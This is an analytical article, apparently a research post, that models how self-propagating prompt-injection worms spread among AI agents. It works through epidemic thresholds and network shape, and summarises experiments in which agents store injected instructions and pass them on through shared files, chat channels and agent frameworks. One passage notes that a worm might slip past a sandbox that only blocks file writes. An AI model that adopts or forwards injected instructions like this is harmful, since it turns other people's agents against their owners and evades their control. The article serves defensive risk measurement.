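If k = 5, ASR = 0.40 and r = 0.05, then b = ln 3 = 1.10 and g = −ln 0.95 = 0.051, so the infected share settles at 1 − 0.051/1.10, or about 95%. If k = 1, ASR = 0.63 and r = 0.5, then b = 0.49 and g = 0.69, so owners clean up agents faster than the worm infects them, and the worm dies out. The table gives three more cases.

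| Contacts per cycle (k) | Success rate (ASR) | Recovery rate (r) | Settled infected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0% |

The researchers measured only one of these inputs, the success rate. It makes little difference in the first two rows, where doubling it raises the infected share by two percentage points. The recovery rate and the number of contacts matter much more, but both are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues call five contacts a conservative choice, but they did not measure how many agents a typical OpenClaw agent communicates with.

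Population size changes the number of infected agents but not the share at which infection settles. At a settled share of 95%, about 38,000 agents would be infected in a population of 40,000. In a population of 400,000, about 380,000 would be infected, and the worm would take roughly two more cycles to reach that number. Unlike a scanning worm, a self-propagating prompt doesn't search at random, so it doesn't spread faster when there are more agents elsewhere.

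The paper describes the 40,000 only as active OpenClaw instances, although the number is close to the 40,214 that SecurityScorecard found in February. Whether or not the figure came from that scan, a better scan would not improve the projection, because even a perfect count of public control panels would measure the wrong population and would not measure contacts or recovery.

An outbreak keeps going when b exceeds g, which requires k × ASR to be greater than r/(1 − r). With a recovery rate of 0.05, the threshold is 0.053, so a worm with a success rate of 0.40 could persist if each agent contacted a new one about every eight cycles. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the same worm would need more than 2.5 contacts per agent per cycle.

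Papadopoulos and colleagues give a simpler version of this rule. If each contact passes on the infection with probability p, the infection tends to spread exponentially when infected agents meet more than 1/p others. For p = 0.40, the threshold is again 2.5 agents, but counted over the whole time an agent is infectious.

Both rules assume that the contacts are new. But an agent in a chat group of six may talk to the same five agents in every cycle. Once the worm has infected all six, it can spread further only through a member that also belongs to another group. The projection treats the 40,000 agents as one evenly mixed population, so it probably overestimates how quickly the worm would spread between groups.

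### Uneven networks

Some agents have far more contacts than others, which can let a worm persist even when the average number of contacts is low. A well-connected agent is more likely to catch the worm and can then pass it to more agents. If k is an agent's number of contacts, a standard approximation from network epidemiology makes early growth depend on the average of k² divided by the average of k, rather than on the average of k alone. If all agents have the same number of contacts, this ratio equals the average of k.

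For example, suppose nine in ten agents have 0.5 contacts per cycle (k) and the tenth has 5.5. The average k is still 1, but the average of k² is 3.25, so the worm initially spreads as if every agent had 3.25 contacts per cycle. With a success rate of 0.63 and a recovery rate of 0.5, k × ASR rises from 0.63 to about 2, which is above the threshold of 1. A worm that would die out if contacts were spread evenly could therefore persist in this network.

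Activity in real agent networks seems to be uneven. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) mapped the replies among 5,981 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents replied to an average of 11.7 others, but the median was 1, because a few agents wrote a large share of the replies. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also found that a small group of agents started an unusually large number of interactions.

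These figures can't replace the assumed k = 5. They are totals for the whole period studied, not contacts per cycle, and an agent may read many posts without replying. The formula also assumes that the agents that easily catch a worm are the ones that spread it widely, but only about 20% of the reply links ran in both directions. An agent that reads and answers thousands of posts could easily catch a worm, but it would spread the worm widely only if many other agents read its replies.

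Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the effect of network shape directly, with teams of six coding agents. In one arrangement, the first infected agent could message all the others. In the other, it could message only one, which had to pass the idea on. Adoption was much lower in the second arrangement, although the number of agents was the same.

### Shared files and different frameworks

A prompt can also spread between agents that never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated workplaces and households where each person had a private assistant running on OpenClaw. The assistants could not contact each other, but their owners asked them to read and write shared files. An assistant that read an infected report could store the hostile instructions in its memory and later put them into a new document, which someone else's assistant would then read.

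In the largest simulations, each with 30 assistants, the infection reached 60% to 100% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models tested, had the lowest infection rates. No assistant needed to accept an incoming connection, so an exposure count could have been zero throughout.

The main version of this attack needed outgoing connections because infected assistants sent their new files to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the hostile text. A company could block it by letting its assistants contact only approved addresses. The researchers also describe a version without the server, but the text then degrades as assistants summarise and rewrite it.

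The results support measuring contacts instead of counting agents. An assistant that read an infected file adopted the hostile goal at least 69% of the time, whichever model it used. But only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were infected, so the spread depended mainly on which assistants read which files. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas the AgentWorm projection shows exponential growth in its early stage.

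The spread was also very uneven. Assistants infected early in an outbreak each infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but 53% of all infected assistants infected none. The 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps.

In a separate experiment from May 2026, a prompt spread between agents built on different software. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three open-source agent frameworks, left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. The attacker could only place text where an agent would read it. From one message, the worm completed a three-hop chain within each framework and another chain across frameworks. Nobody had to click anything or adapt the message for the next framework.

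The worm relied on files that agents regularly check for work to do. An infected agent would read the hostile text at its next scheduled check and post it to a shared channel. The time between checks therefore limited how fast the worm spread, just as the scanning rate limits a worm that searches for hosts.

The experiment shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Zha and Wang don't report how many chains they attempted. They give success rates of 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the number of trials, and both models were old by 2026. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on a count of one product, because a scan for OpenClaw panels would miss the other frameworks even if every agent in the chain had a public address.

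Zha and Wang also found a possible gap in sandbox protection. When they stopped agents from writing files, the worm could no longer survive a restart, but agents could still pass it on. AgentWorm failed in the sandbox because it depended on saved instructions, and the researchers started a new session before testing whether it would spread. A worm that an agent forwards immediately might therefore get past a sandbox that only discards file changes.

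These are all experiments, but hostile text already appears in places agents read. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours. It also cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. Neither case shows a prompt spreading among real people's agents.

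### How many scanned MCP services could carry text between agents

Some of the MCP servers counted as exposed could help a prompt spread, because one agent can write text to them and another can read it. Three of the groups in the Censys survey fit this description best.

| Group | Services | How text could pass between agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent memory | 642 | One agent stores a note that another retrieves |
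| Communication | 246 | An agent reads and sends emails, chat messages or posts |
| Agent frameworks | 128 | One agent gives work to another |

The total is 1,016, or 8% of the 12,520 services in the April count. Since a service can belong to several groups, the number of distinct services could be as low as 642, or 5%.

Other groups of services might also count. Censys found 166 services connected to business platforms such as Slack and Jira, 49 for managing code, and 27 for support tickets. Including all of these would raise the total to 1,258, or 10%.

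The bigger uncertainty is that more than half of all the services are unclassified, including about 5,300 that list tools. If the three main groups were as common among these 5,300 as among the classified services, they would add roughly 900, for a total of about 1,900, or 15% of all services. That is only a guess, because servers with unusual tool names may do quite different things.

Many of the 1,016 may not connect agents. A memory server with one user can't pass a prompt to anyone else's agent, and some of the listed tools may not work. But one shared server could connect hundreds of agents while adding only one to the count. The largest channels, such as Telegram, Slack and GitHub, would not show up as exposed agent software, since people are supposed to reach them over the internet.

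### Why an exposure count may still help

An open gateway could be the first entry point for a self-propagating prompt. An intruder who controls one can edit the agent's standing instructions directly, without first having to get the model to follow an injected prompt. The agent could then post the self-propagating prompt in channels where people and other agents already trust its messages.

How much the number of open gateways matters depends on how well the prompt spreads. In the AgentWorm model with five contacts, a success rate of 0.40 and a recovery rate of 0.05, a single infection is expected to grow to about 95% of the population. An infection that started from 866 open gateways (the rough January estimate used earlier) would reach that level only six or seven cycles sooner.

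Entry points matter more if the prompt spreads poorly. With one contact, a success rate of 0.63 and a recovery rate of 0.5, each infected agent passes the prompt to about 0.7 others before its owner cleans it up. Each starting infection leads to about 3.4 infections in total, including itself. An attacker who began with 866 open gateways could therefore infect about 2,900 agents before the outbreak died out, and could repeat the attack if the gateways stayed open. Closing them would prevent nearly all of those infections, so a count of gateways that strangers can control would be quite informative in this case.

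The best available data doesn't support treating exposure as a sign of careless configuration. The idea is plausible, because someone who accidentally puts a control panel on the internet may also be more likely to leave the sandbox off or let the agent follow anyone's instructions.

Zhang and colleagues collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could analyse, 51 (62%) set up authentication for the gateway, but none turned on the sandbox. Even the owners who set up authentication had therefore left their agents open to the worm. If almost nobody uses the sandbox, knowing which gateways are exposed doesn't help identify the owners who don't use it.

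The files may not be typical, because most owners don't publish their settings and many of the files were templates. A file that doesn't mention authentication may belong to a gateway that uses the default token. A better test would compare sandbox use on public and private gateways, but a scan can't detect that setting on either kind.

### What would measure this risk better

The most useful missing information is probably which agents read each other's text. Chat platforms could count the agents in each group, and those in more than one, without publishing any messages. Companies could do the same for shared documents. These counts would replace the assumed value of k and show where a few agents or files connect many others. Checking those agents and files first would be efficient if real networks resemble the simulated ones, where the three assistants that spread the infection most were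 also the most widely read in their runs.

A second measure is the share of agents that can change their own standing instructions after reading a stranger's text. Researchers could test this on volunteers' agents with a harmless instruction, such as adding a specific word to a settings file. The result would be more informative than a success rate from default installations because it would reflect the restrictions people actually use. The test should also record whether agents pass the text on without saving it, as they did in Zha and Wang's experiment.

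Sandbox use would be easier to measure, because OpenClaw could report the setting with the owner's permission. Suppose a sandboxed agent can neither catch nor pass on the worm, and each agent has five contacts at a success rate of 0.63. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the worm would die out if at least 69% of agents used the sandbox. With a recovery rate of 0.05, about 98% would have to use it. A survey of sandbox use therefore needs to be paired with an estimate of recovery time.

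Recovery time is the average period between an agent's infection and its clean-up. A recovery rate of 0.05 per cycle means a recovery time of about 20 cycles, but nobody has measured either the rate or how long a cycle lasts for ordinary users. Companies could estimate recovery time by planting a harmless marker in some of their own agents' instructions and recording how long it takes someone to find and remove it. They should then check whether the marker returns, because an agent with a clean memory can pick up the same prompt again from an old document.
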